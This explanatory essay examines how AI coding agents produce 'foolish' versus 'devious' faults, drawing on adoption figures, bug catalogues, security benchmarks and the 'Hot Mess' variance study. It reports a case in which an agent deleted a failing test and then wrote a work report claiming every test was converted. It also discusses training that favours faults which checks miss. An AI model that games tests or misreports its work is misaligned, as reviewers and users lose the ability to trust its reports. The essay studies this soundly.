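# Foolish and devious errors in AI systems, and what they mean for delegating code and critical tasks

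## Foolish errors, devious errors, and why the difference matters

AI systems write a large and growing share of the world's new software, and like all software, it contains faults. Some faults are foolish, made because the system could not do better or failed to detect the problem. Others are devious, meaning that they misrepresent the work in a way that helps it pass a check. Anyone who delegates programming to an AI system, whether for a hobby website or a hospital's drug pumps, needs some idea of how common each kind is, because a check that catches foolish errors well can let devious ones through.

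### From request to release

Much of this work now goes through a coding agent, an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to carry out a request written in ordinary language. The agent works on its own for a while, then returns the changed code and a work report, its own account of what it did and achieved. The full record of the agent's messages, commands and results is called the transcript. Transcripts are long, and a busy user may never open one.

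Testing comes next. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. An integration test does this for several parts working together. Then a reviewer, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, reads the changes alongside the work report and either approves them or sends them back. Release puts the approved code into use. An escaped fault is one that passes every check and ends up in the released code.

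*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, describes a real session in which an agent was removing a feature called auto-commit from a program and had to convert the integration tests that relied on it. The agent deleted one test that was failing. It recorded the deletion in its reasoning, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". Immediately afterwards, it wrote a work report with the heading "Integration Tests Converted" and a green tick, and claimed 16 converted tests in the file from which it had just deleted one.

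The later steps in the chain now have little evidence that a test was deleted. All the remaining tests can pass, and the reviewer reads that the conversion is complete. To discover the deletion, someone would have to compare the list of tests before and after the job, or open the transcript. Judging by its name, the missing test checked that the program could resume work from the current branch of the code. The program may still be able to do this, but that test will no longer catch the problem if it can't.

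How developers train these models may partly explain such a report. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it by reward. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may be a thumbs-up from a human rater, as *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes, or it may come from an automatic test that the model's code passes or fails.

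### How much code AI writes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its October 2026 prospectus for a stock-market listing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, a modification or a whole set of changes. The company also does not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human editing. Anthropic has elsewhere given more specific figures. According to the news site The Decoder, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering Anthropic's production codebase, which runs its working products, and the company's leadership put the total above 90% when scripts and experiments were included. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the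 production share was in the low single digits.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports a similar rise at Google, where AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with human developers reviewing the output.

Both companies sell AI, so they may be unusual. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) studied projects on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. They searched 12,794 projects started since late August 2025 for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files or an agent's signature on a commit (a saved set of changes). They found traces in 72% of these projects, compared with 26% of some 128,000 older ones. The median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30% in the new projects and about 10% in the old.

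These numbers could be too low or too high. Users can easily switch off an agent's signature, and Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents wrote many of the commits counted as human, because the median "human" commit adds 29 lines in the new projects and 10 in the old, an implausibly large increase for people writing code by hand. But their sample includes only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and a project that gets that big within a few months is more likely to have had an agent's help.

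The volume of code makes careful review harder. Montoro reports that daily code per engineer at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, and that engineers increasingly direct and review work they once wrote line by line. At that ratio, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 is now responsible for more than 4,500. It is hard to see how anyone could read that much code with the care they once gave to 100 lines, while the work report takes only a minute to read. Anthropic still relies on human supervision. In its amended prospectus of 2 November, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

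### What shapes the fault

A foolish error is a fault that comes from a lack of ability, attention or context, and is not shaped by the check the work must pass. A devious error is a fault or false statement that is shaped by that check. It makes the work look better than it is, and would probably have taken a different form under a different check.

Neither definition refers to the machine's intentions. A moth that matches the bark under it fools birds without having planned its colouring, which evolved because birds ate the moths they could see. The definitions leave open the separate dispute over whether deception in the full sense requires an intention.

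The session with the deleted test is useful for trying them out, because readers can interpret the same few lines of transcript in at least three ways.

The omission may have been an oversight. The agent had divided the job into phases, and its report marks each phase as done. The deletion was a detail inside phase four and could have been lost in the summarising. The agent had noted the deletion a few lines earlier, so an oversight would have to be a lapse of attention. But a merely inattentive agent should also sometimes forget to mention a success, or list as broken something that it has already fixed.

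If across many sessions the omissions nearly all flatter the agent, a habit from training explains them better. Suppose graders in training gave higher marks to a report with every item ticked than to one that admitted an omission, and seldom counted the tests. Training would then reinforce the habit of writing fully ticked reports, and the agent would keep writing them in real use without any calculation about the user. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, raises this possibility for what Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to appear to have done well at the expense of doing well. Training tasks that reward this behaviour could produce it, and it could then carry over into ordinary work.

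The agent may instead have deceived the user. If so, something in the model represented that the user would object to the deletion, and the agent left it out of the report for that reason. The best evidence for this is that the agent's notes mention the deletion but its report to the user doesn't. However, the notes that Zhang reproduces contain nothing about what the user would think or want to know. They go from the deletion to the remaining achievements, and then to writing "a brief summary". This is some evidence against deceit, though not decisive, since a model's written reasoning need not contain everything that influences its output.

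The false report would be a foolish error if it came from an oversight, and a devious one if it came from habit or deceit. For a reviewer looking at only this set of changes, it hardly matters whether the cause was habit or deceit, because the report is misleading in the same way. The difference matters when the check changes. A habit stays the same until further training alters it, so a user who starts asking "which tests did you delete?" may well get a straight answer, but an agent that was deliberately concealing the deletion could adjust to the new question immediately.

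One session can also contain both kinds of error. The agent's initial failure to convert the test looks like inability, and nothing in the transcript suggests otherwise, but what it did next may have been devious.

### Why an average detection rate can mislead

People have long practice in catching mistakes. Schneier and Sanders point to hospital staff, who mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards, and to casinos, which rotate their dealers because attention fades. These routines work because human mistakes follow patterns. Mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows and increase with fatigue, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders argued in early 2025 that language models err at seemingly random points across all subjects, and with undiminished confidence. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the argument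 is still a reason not to assume that a check that works on human programmers will work equally well on an agent.

Scattered errors have one merit, which is that you can measure how well a check catches them. If you run a few thousand known faults through the check and count the misses, the miss rate should hold for the next few thousand, as long as the mix of faults stays the same.

Devious errors break that proviso. Imagine a check that misses 1% of common faults and 60% of a rare kind, where the rare kind makes up 5% of the total. Out of 1,000 faults, 950 are common and between nine and ten of those escape; 50 are rare and 30 of those escape. That is about 40 escaped faults in all, a miss rate of 4%, and the maker of the check could truthfully advertise that it catches 96% of faults. More generally, if the rare kind makes up a share *q* of all faults, then

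miss rate = 0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.60 × *q* = 0.01 + 0.59*q*

and the result depends heavily on *q*:

| Share of faults that are of the rare kind | Miss rate | Escaped faults per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 40 |
| 20% | 12.8% | 128 |
| 50% | 30.5% | 305 |
| 100% | 60.0% | 600 |

All the rows use the same check and differ only in where the faults fall. If the faults tend to fall where the check is weak, the miss rate approaches 60%.

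Training can shift a model's faults toward the kind that checks miss, even if the model has no notion of a check. Suppose, as a crude model of training by reward, that each round strengthens each kind of fault in proportion to how often the check misses it. The check is 60 times as likely to miss a fault of the rare kind as one of the common kind, so each round multiplies the rare kind's odds by 60. Those odds start at 5 to 95. After one round they are 300 to 95, so the rare kind makes up 76% of all faults and the miss rate is about 46%. After a second round the rare kind makes up more than 99%, and the miss rate is just under 60%. Real training is far messier. It also makes the model better at the task, which removes faults of every kind, and the check in training is seldom the same as the check in use. But where both checks miss the same faults, training still pushes toward those faults.

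A better agent does not necessarily help either. Suppose a new model makes only 100 faults where the old one made 1,000, but all 100 are of the kind that the check tends to miss. Sixty then escape the check, compared with 40 before, so users run into 50% more faults even though the model makes a tenth as many.

An average detection rate is therefore reliable only for authors who make foolish errors, and only while their mix of faults stays steady. If an author's errors may be devious, it is safer to plan around the miss rate on the worst kind of fault. That rate is harder to measure because someone has to think of that kind of fault first.

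The remedies differ as well. A foolish agent needs more ability, more context or another look at the problem. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which should help against errors that vary from one answer to the next. It would do little against a habit of overstating success, since most of the answers would show the same habit. For that, it is more promising to change what training rewards, or to check the work against evidence that the agent does not write itself. In the case of the deleted test, a short script that counted the tests before and after the job would have exposed the deletion, whichever reading of the transcript is right. But if developers made that script part of the training score, an agent could satisfy it by keeping the test's name and deleting its contents.

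## How AI-written code goes wrong

AI-written code can be wrong in many ways. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) compiled the most detailed catalogue so far in *AI-Generated Code Issues*. They searched GitHub for commits in which developers blamed an AI tool for the fault they were fixing, read shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model had apologised for a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI. This gave them about 870 confirmed cases, which they sorted into 87 types. In about 39% of cases, the program did the wrong thing or left out part of its job, and about a quarter were errors that stop a program from building or starting. The catalogue can include only faults that someone noticed and attributed to AI, so it shows the variety of faults better than how often they occur.

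### Plausible logic, missing context and invented functions

Wrong logic is hard to spot when the code looks reasonable. One developer found that Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no apparent reason. In another project, Copilot updated a software library to a newer version and changed the checksum, a long string that a program uses to verify a download. The version number was right but the checksum was made up, so the script would have fetched the correct file and then rejected it. Copilot could not have got the real checksum from the surrounding code, but a model that predicts text can easily produce a string that looks like one.

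A tiny slip in AI-written code can crash a system. Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) describes a language model that changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving a block of code from one file to another. In a loop, "break" ends the looping and "continue" starts the next round. The change turned an error-logging statement into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes the blog, calls this a failure of processing integrity and argues that this exact failure is easy to patch but the general problem is much harder to solve. A person would normally cut and paste the block, which cannot alter it, but a model may retype the whole block, with a small chance of error at every word.

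Other faults arise because an agent works from the files it has opened, and a large codebase has thousands. Half of the people Tufano and colleagues interviewed complained of duplicated code, and one developer in the shared conversations pointed out that the model had rebuilt a display component the project already had. A model may also call a real function that does a different job. In one repository, the code called "selectRelevantChunks" where it needed "selectChunks", and the developer admitted missing this in review. During a long session, the model can also lose earlier context. One developer asked for methods that fill in default values and got them, but when the developer then asked for the program to handle more types of data, the model added the new types and dropped the methods. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had seen requested features go missing.

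Models also invent functions. In one conversation, ChatGPT called a function that did not exist for that type of object. When the developer reported the error, it apologised and proposed several more fixes that failed in similar ways, and after a few rounds it was back at the original problem. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), since extended to cover 126 studies up to June 2026, found that the literature most often reports functional bugs and stability bugs, and attributes a substantial proportion of them to hallucination. Much of that literature tested models that wrote code without running it. An agent that compiles and runs its own work should catch most invented functions, because the program stops at the first call to one, but a poll in the wrong order produces no such error.

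The person who requests the code is often partly responsible for its faults. Tufano and colleagues could identify a cause in 186 cases, and in 70 of them the cause was the request, usually because its requirements were incomplete. All 20 interviewees admitted that their own prompts had caused some of the faults.

### Errors that vanish

When something fails in a Python program, Python raises an exception, which stops the program unless some part of the code catches it. Catching exceptions is often right, since a shop's website should not go down because one customer's card was declined. But code can also catch the exception and carry on as if nothing had happened. The program has then absorbed the error, as in this payment routine:

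```python
def charge(order):
    try:
        gateway.pay(order.card, order.total)
        order.status = "paid"
    except Exception as error:
        log.warning("payment problem: %s", error)
    return {"success": True}
```

`gateway.pay` calls an outside service to move the money. If the bank declines the card or the network drops, the call raises an exception, and Python skips the next line and jumps to the `except` block, which writes a warning to a log file. The last line runs whether or not the payment succeeded, and it reports success, so the shop sends the goods. The order is still recorded as unpaid, so the warehouse and accounting records no longer match, and the program keeps running despite the mismatch.

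A test of normal use would replace the payment service with a stand-in that accepts every card, then check that `charge` reports success and that the order is marked as paid. Both checks pass, but the `except` block never runs, so successful test purchases can't reveal the fault. To find it, someone has to write a test in which the stand-in refuses the card, and check what `charge` reports, because a test that only checked for a crash would also pass.

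Returning `False` after every exception isn't enough, either. If the connection times out, the bank may already have taken the money, and a customer who is told that the payment failed may pay twice. The routine needs a third result, "unknown", and a way to check with the bank later, even though a request to "charge the customer's card" doesn't specify any of this.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives a similar example and tries to measure how common the pattern is. Parris built a scanner that looks for code likely to conceal failure, and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 human-written files matched for language and size. It flagged 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.8. The largest gap was in exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI group and 185 in the human group. The ratio is provisional because it comes from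 one person's work with a home-made tool, and some of the flagged code may be harmless or deliberate. The catalogue by Tufano and colleagues has only 13 cases of inadequate error handling. Such faults may be rarer than Parris suggests, or developers may seldom notice them.

It is hard to say whether an absorbed error is foolish or devious. Parris suggests that models learn to write code that does not crash because, during training, human raters and simple tests penalize a crash more than a wrong answer. If so, the checks have shaped the error, which makes it devious in the sense used here, even though nobody has lied. But human programmers also write code that swallows exceptions, as Parris's comparison group shows, and models could have picked up the habit from them. Parris proposes comparing models before and after training on human feedback, which could help decide between the two explanations.

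### Security holes

A security hole may do no harm until an attacker looks for it. Tests of normal use miss it, as they miss the fault in the payment routine, because they don't include the input that triggers it.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest broad benchmark of security in agent-written code. It is based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the code around it and asked an agent to write that code again, once as a single function, once as a whole file and once as a larger part of the project. This made 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

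Researchers tested six models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. The models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and resisted the attack, at 25.1% of tasks, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, and they used that model to help write the tests and instructions, though its own results were in the middle.

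In one attempt, Kimi-K3 worked carefully but still wrote code with a security flaw. The task was to rebuild a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi-K3 read eleven files for context, wrote the code, and tested it with its own script, which it expanded from 27 checks to 33 after finding and fixing a bug. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the default version of a file reader, which lets the uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates, and an attacker can exploit that. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same reader.

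Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases, building every task around a spot where the original developers had left a security hole themselves, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. It is also not quite fair to expect an agent to guess an unstated rule, such as which customer data a page may reveal. To test how much it mattered that the prompts didn't mention security, the researchers reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two others gained more than 15 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely moved. The reminder is therefore well worth adding, but every model still failed more than half of the tasks with it.

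A second benchmark, SusVibes, shows a similar gap on Python projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review that retested frontier models in October 2026, reports that every model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

Some security flaws in AI-written code come from the code already in the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in a missing piece of C or C++ code where careless memory handling would allow an attack. The agents did this in two versions of the same project, one where similar code elsewhere was safe and one where it had the flaw. The researchers built 20 such pairs and tested five models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All five wrote less secure code in the flawed version, by 35 points on average.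 GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%.

The effect was much smaller, about 3 points, when agents wrote a self-contained web application next to insecure ones they did not need to consult. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the gap in the C and C++ tasks but did not eliminate it.

Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to review the vulnerable code for bugs. In 70% of cases on average, the agents identified the hole they had just introduced. They knew enough to spot it but had not applied that knowledge while writing, so most of these holes were foolish errors of attention rather than ability.

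### Comparisons with human code

Human programmers make all these mistakes too, so it is fairer to compare AI-written code with theirs. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) is the largest such comparison. The researchers took 507,044 human-written Python and Java functions from GitHub and had three models write their own version of each from its description. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers then checked all the code with static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program.

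| Author | Python functions with a defect | Java functions with a defect | Python functions with a vulnerability | Java functions with a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 34.3% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.7% | 35.3% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Neither the humans nor the models clearly produced fewer defects, and "defect" is defined broadly here. Almost half of the human defects in Python were breaches of a single convention about which parts of an object other code should touch, which experienced programmers often break on purpose. The security results are more consistent, with every model doing worse than the humans in both languages. The AI functions were also much shorter, which widens the gap per line. GPT-3.5-turbo's Python functions averaged 6.9 lines, against 12.7 for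 the human versions, and had nearly three times as many flagged security problems per line. But the results are weak evidence about an agent of late 2026, because these models are old and wrote isolated functions with no project to look at and no chance to test anything.

Two studies from September 2026 followed agents' work in real projects, and they seem to disagree about whether it goes wrong more often than human work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, that popular open-source projects had accepted. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' changes and 2.34% of the human ones needed a confirmed fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found big differences between products.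 Projects reverted, or undid, 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by humans and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. Agents' code was less likely than human code to contain a suspicious security pattern (2.9% against 4.6%).

The comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is more convincing than Kraishan's. Kraishan's revert figures cover 17,756 Codex changes, but only 9,750 changes by all the agents combined came from repositories that also supplied human changes. Many of the Codex changes therefore came from different projects than the human ones. Kraishan also identified reverts from the wording of later commits to the same file, which may have undone something else. Still, the gap between products is a good reason to distrust any single figure for "AI code". Both studies use changes from around the first half of 2025, and agents have improved since. Even in that period,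 more than 96% of the agents' accepted changes needed no confirmed fix in the first month.

Companies that sell fixes for these problems tend to quote larger numbers. One example is CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Its sponsored article on the Stack Overflow blog, *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, claims that AI creates 1.7 times as many bugs as humans, based on a scan of 470 public repositories. The article reports 75% more logic and correctness errors in AI-written pull requests and roughly three times as many readability problems, though humans made more typos. The 1.7 ratio is close to the 1.62 that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, but CodeRabbit counted problems in the code, including formatting, while the academic study counted accepted changes that somebody later had to fix.

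The best guide to current ability is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind Devin, designed to test whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. In an earlier version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change had to pass hidden tests and was then graded against the maintainer's own requirements, which covered correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Both companies have products to sell, but the score is still impressive, because maintainers can reject a change that works perfectly.

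### How different are AI mistakes from human ones?

We can use this evidence to test Schneier and Sanders's argument that AI mistakes, unlike human ones, are both scattered and confident. They wrote that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. If that were true of code, a reviewer wouldn't know where to look for errors.

The security results count against the first half of the argument, because the flaws were partly predictable. Across the six models combined, Wu and colleagues found working and secure code in 34% of memory-safety tasks, where the defence is usually a local check, such as whether data will fit in the space reserved for it. The figure was 2.4% for tasks where the program had to refuse to fetch certain addresses for an attacker, and 0.7% for tasks where it had to withhold sensitive information. Every model did best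 on memory safety, and these last two areas were the weakest. The security holes that Sun and colleagues studied were also predictable, since they tended to appear near similar code with the same flaw. Reviewers could therefore look first at places where safety depends on an unwritten rule, or where the surrounding code is already bad.

There is better evidence for the claim about confidence. ChatGPT kept suggesting nonexistent functions in the same assured tone, and some of the developers who spoke to Tufano and colleagues complained of tools "boldly lying" after failing to solve a problem. Nineteen of the 20 developers mentioned subtle bugs that are hard to see by reading the code. The agents in the experiment by Sun and colleagues didn't warn of holes when they delivered their code, but they could usually identify one when asked to look for bugs.

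Developers are divided on whether the mistakes look human. Eight of the 20 interviewees thought that many faults in AI code resemble those that people make, though almost all said that AI-specific bugs exist too. Three compared the faults to a junior developer's. These are impressions from a small group recruited through the researchers' personal contacts. Cotroneo and colleagues measured a difference, at least in older models. Human code had more tangled logic and poor exception handling, while AI code had more unused inputs and leftover debugging statements. Schneier and Sanders acknowledged that some of the oddities are familiar from people, such as losing track of the middle of a long document. The methods that vanished halfway through a conversation look like a similar lapse.

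AI mistakes in code do cluster, but in different patterns from a person's. A programmer's mistakes depend largely on what that programmer knows, while an agent's depend heavily on what the request and the nearby code make explicit, so an agent's skill in one part of a job is a poor guide to the rest. Kimi-K3, for example, wrote 33 careful checks for an import feature but left it vulnerable to malicious files. Someone who saw a colleague write those checks would reasonably assume that the colleague had also thought about malicious files.

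## Whether the errors are random or systematic

Kimi-K3 left its import feature open to malicious files in one attempt at the task. A second attempt would probably be safe if the model makes this mistake only one time in ten, but there is no point in running it again if it makes the mistake every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, devised a way to measure this difference. The researchers, most of them connected with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

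### Bias and variance

A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too heavy has a bias. If its reading jumps around each time you weigh the same bag of flour, it has variance. Statisticians split the average squared error of repeated measurements into these two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual results and their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

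error incoherence = variance / error

To measure whether a model's errors are random or systematic, researchers give it the same task many times and score the results. The runs differ because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. A score of 0 means every run goes wrong in the same way, and a score near 1 means the errors change from run to run.

For code, Hägele and colleagues scored each test 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose a fault makes one test fail in a share *q* of runs. The squared error is 1 in those runs and 0 in the rest, so it averages *q*. The average score is 1 − *q*, which is *q* below the perfect score, so bias² is *q*². The variance is the remaining *q* − *q*², or *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing the variance by the average squared error gives an incoherence of 1 − *q*.

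| Share of runs with the fault (*q*) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

For a single test, error incoherence is therefore the pass rate. It is more informative across many tests. Two agents might each fail 10 out of 100 tests in every run. One always fails the same ten, so its error incoherence is 0. The other fails a random ten each time and scores 0.9. Both would score 90% on a benchmark, but only the agent with random failures would gain much from a second attempt.

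### Longer runs, larger models

The study tested models current in mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. They also tried to fix real software problems from the benchmark SWE-Bench and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time, though the researchers picked this question as an extreme case.

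The clearest finding is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held for every model and type of task. Since harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error incoherence. However, raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

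Small differences early in a run may explain part of this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and developed into different strategies. The benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted, and it still varied when they set the models to always choose the most likely next word. A longer run gives these differences more time to grow, unless the agent notices and corrects them.

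The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest questions. The errors of Google's Gemma 3 models also became less consistent with size on the hardest questions, while those of Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained tiny models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

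Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They did not offer the same reassurance about bad goals that developers train for by mistake, such as scoring well on a test without doing the task.

### Faults that voting can fix

Hägele and colleagues also tested Schneier and Sanders's suggestion of combining answers, averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. For a fault that appears in a tenth of runs, averaging nine runs would cut the error from 0.10 to 0.02. Half of that 0.02 would be bias, which more runs would not remove.

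You can't average programs as you can numbers, but you can take a majority vote among them. If three runs are independent and each contains the fault with probability *q*, the probability that a majority contain it is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The figures for a vote of five are calculated the same way.

| Fault in a single run | Fault wins a vote of three | Fault wins a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
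| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Majority voting suppresses a fault that appears in fewer than half of the runs, but makes a more common one more likely to get through. If nine out of ten runs produced the payment routine that reports success after a declined card, a majority vote across five runs would pick the faulty version 99% of the time.

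Two correct programs rarely match line by line, so the vote has to compare what they do on the same input. Like an ordinary test, this comparison exposes the payment fault only if somebody thinks to try a declined card.

Voting is at least feasible for code, because each run can work in its own copy of the project. An agent that sends emails or moves money usually can't take an action five times and keep the most common result, a limitation that *The Hot Mess of AI* acknowledges.

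### What the critics objected to

Much of the criticism was about the word "incoherence". In ordinary language, "incoherent" suggests muddled and ineffective. On this measure, however, a model that almost never fails can score close to 1, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. One author accepted the point about the broken model. Another wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, since the study did not measure how many errors a model makes or whether its errors are consistent within a single run.

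The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used the term "incoherence", which the authors later changed to "error-incoherence". They also edited the blog post announcing the study to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of the error, not its amount. One author apologised for writing the post too hastily.

A second dispute was about model size. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, called the abstract selective because in most experiments the larger models' errors were at least as consistent as the smaller ones'. An author replied that this depends on how you weigh the experiments, and that the study claimed only that greater size does not reliably make errors more consistent.

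*An Investigation of Model Coherence*, a re-analysis from October 2026, gives the critics more support. The study's main multiple-choice results use a version of the measure based on logarithms instead of squares. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran some invented answers through the study's own code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scored 0.125. Squared error would give 0.89 and 0.11, so the logarithms are not the main cause of the gap. Any measure of this kind divides by the total error, and an accurate model's few errors are mostly occasional slips.

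Larger models usually get right some questions that smaller models usually get wrong. This can raise their error incoherence even if they change their answers less often. So Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the study's data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The original result is therefore poor evidence that larger models are more erratic.

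The finding that longer reasoning goes with more inconsistency holds up better. One critic thought it obvious, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are a form of variance. But mistakes can be consistent, and in the worked example the inconsistency score falls as a fault becomes more common, so a higher failure rate alone would lower the score. Comparing attempts at the same question also makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out every alternative. Another critic suggested that a short argument may support only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can be made to support any of them, so the link would come from the questions and not from the models. That is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning causes inconsistency, but a user can still treat an unusually long run as a warning sign.

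The most important objection for telling foolish errors from devious ones is that bias can come from inability as well as from a wrong goal. The smallest models in the optimiser experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, and nobody would say they were pursuing a different goal. More capable models should have less bias from inability, but not necessarily less from a wrong goal. The author who replied was unsure what the distinction meant, since a lack of ability can itself make a model behave in a particular way. But the paper does separate two sources of bias: the model may fall short of its training objective, or the objective may differ from what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believed the second source was not a significant problem in their own tasks, but worried that it could come to dominate the error of more capable models.

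The same ambiguity arises with code. An agent might leave a security hole in every run because it doesn't know the safe method, or because its training rewarded code that passed tests that didn't check for security holes. In either case, its error incoherence would be 0.

### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the full analysis on the coding agents of late 2026. Separating chance from task difficulty and model ability requires repeated runs of recent models, which *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of how to predict agents' failures, still listed as future work in November. But several newer benchmarks do include repeated runs, and their results suggest that agents' failures are partly random and partly systematic.

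*SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark from May, ran each agent three times per task. Scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to pass all three times instead of at least once. The drop would be much larger if failures were random and equally likely on every task. An agent that solved half of the tasks at least once would then solve fewer than 1% of all tasks three times out of three, whereas a two- to threefold drop leaves between 17% and 25%. The agent must therefore be solving some tasks fairly reliably and failing others almost every time.

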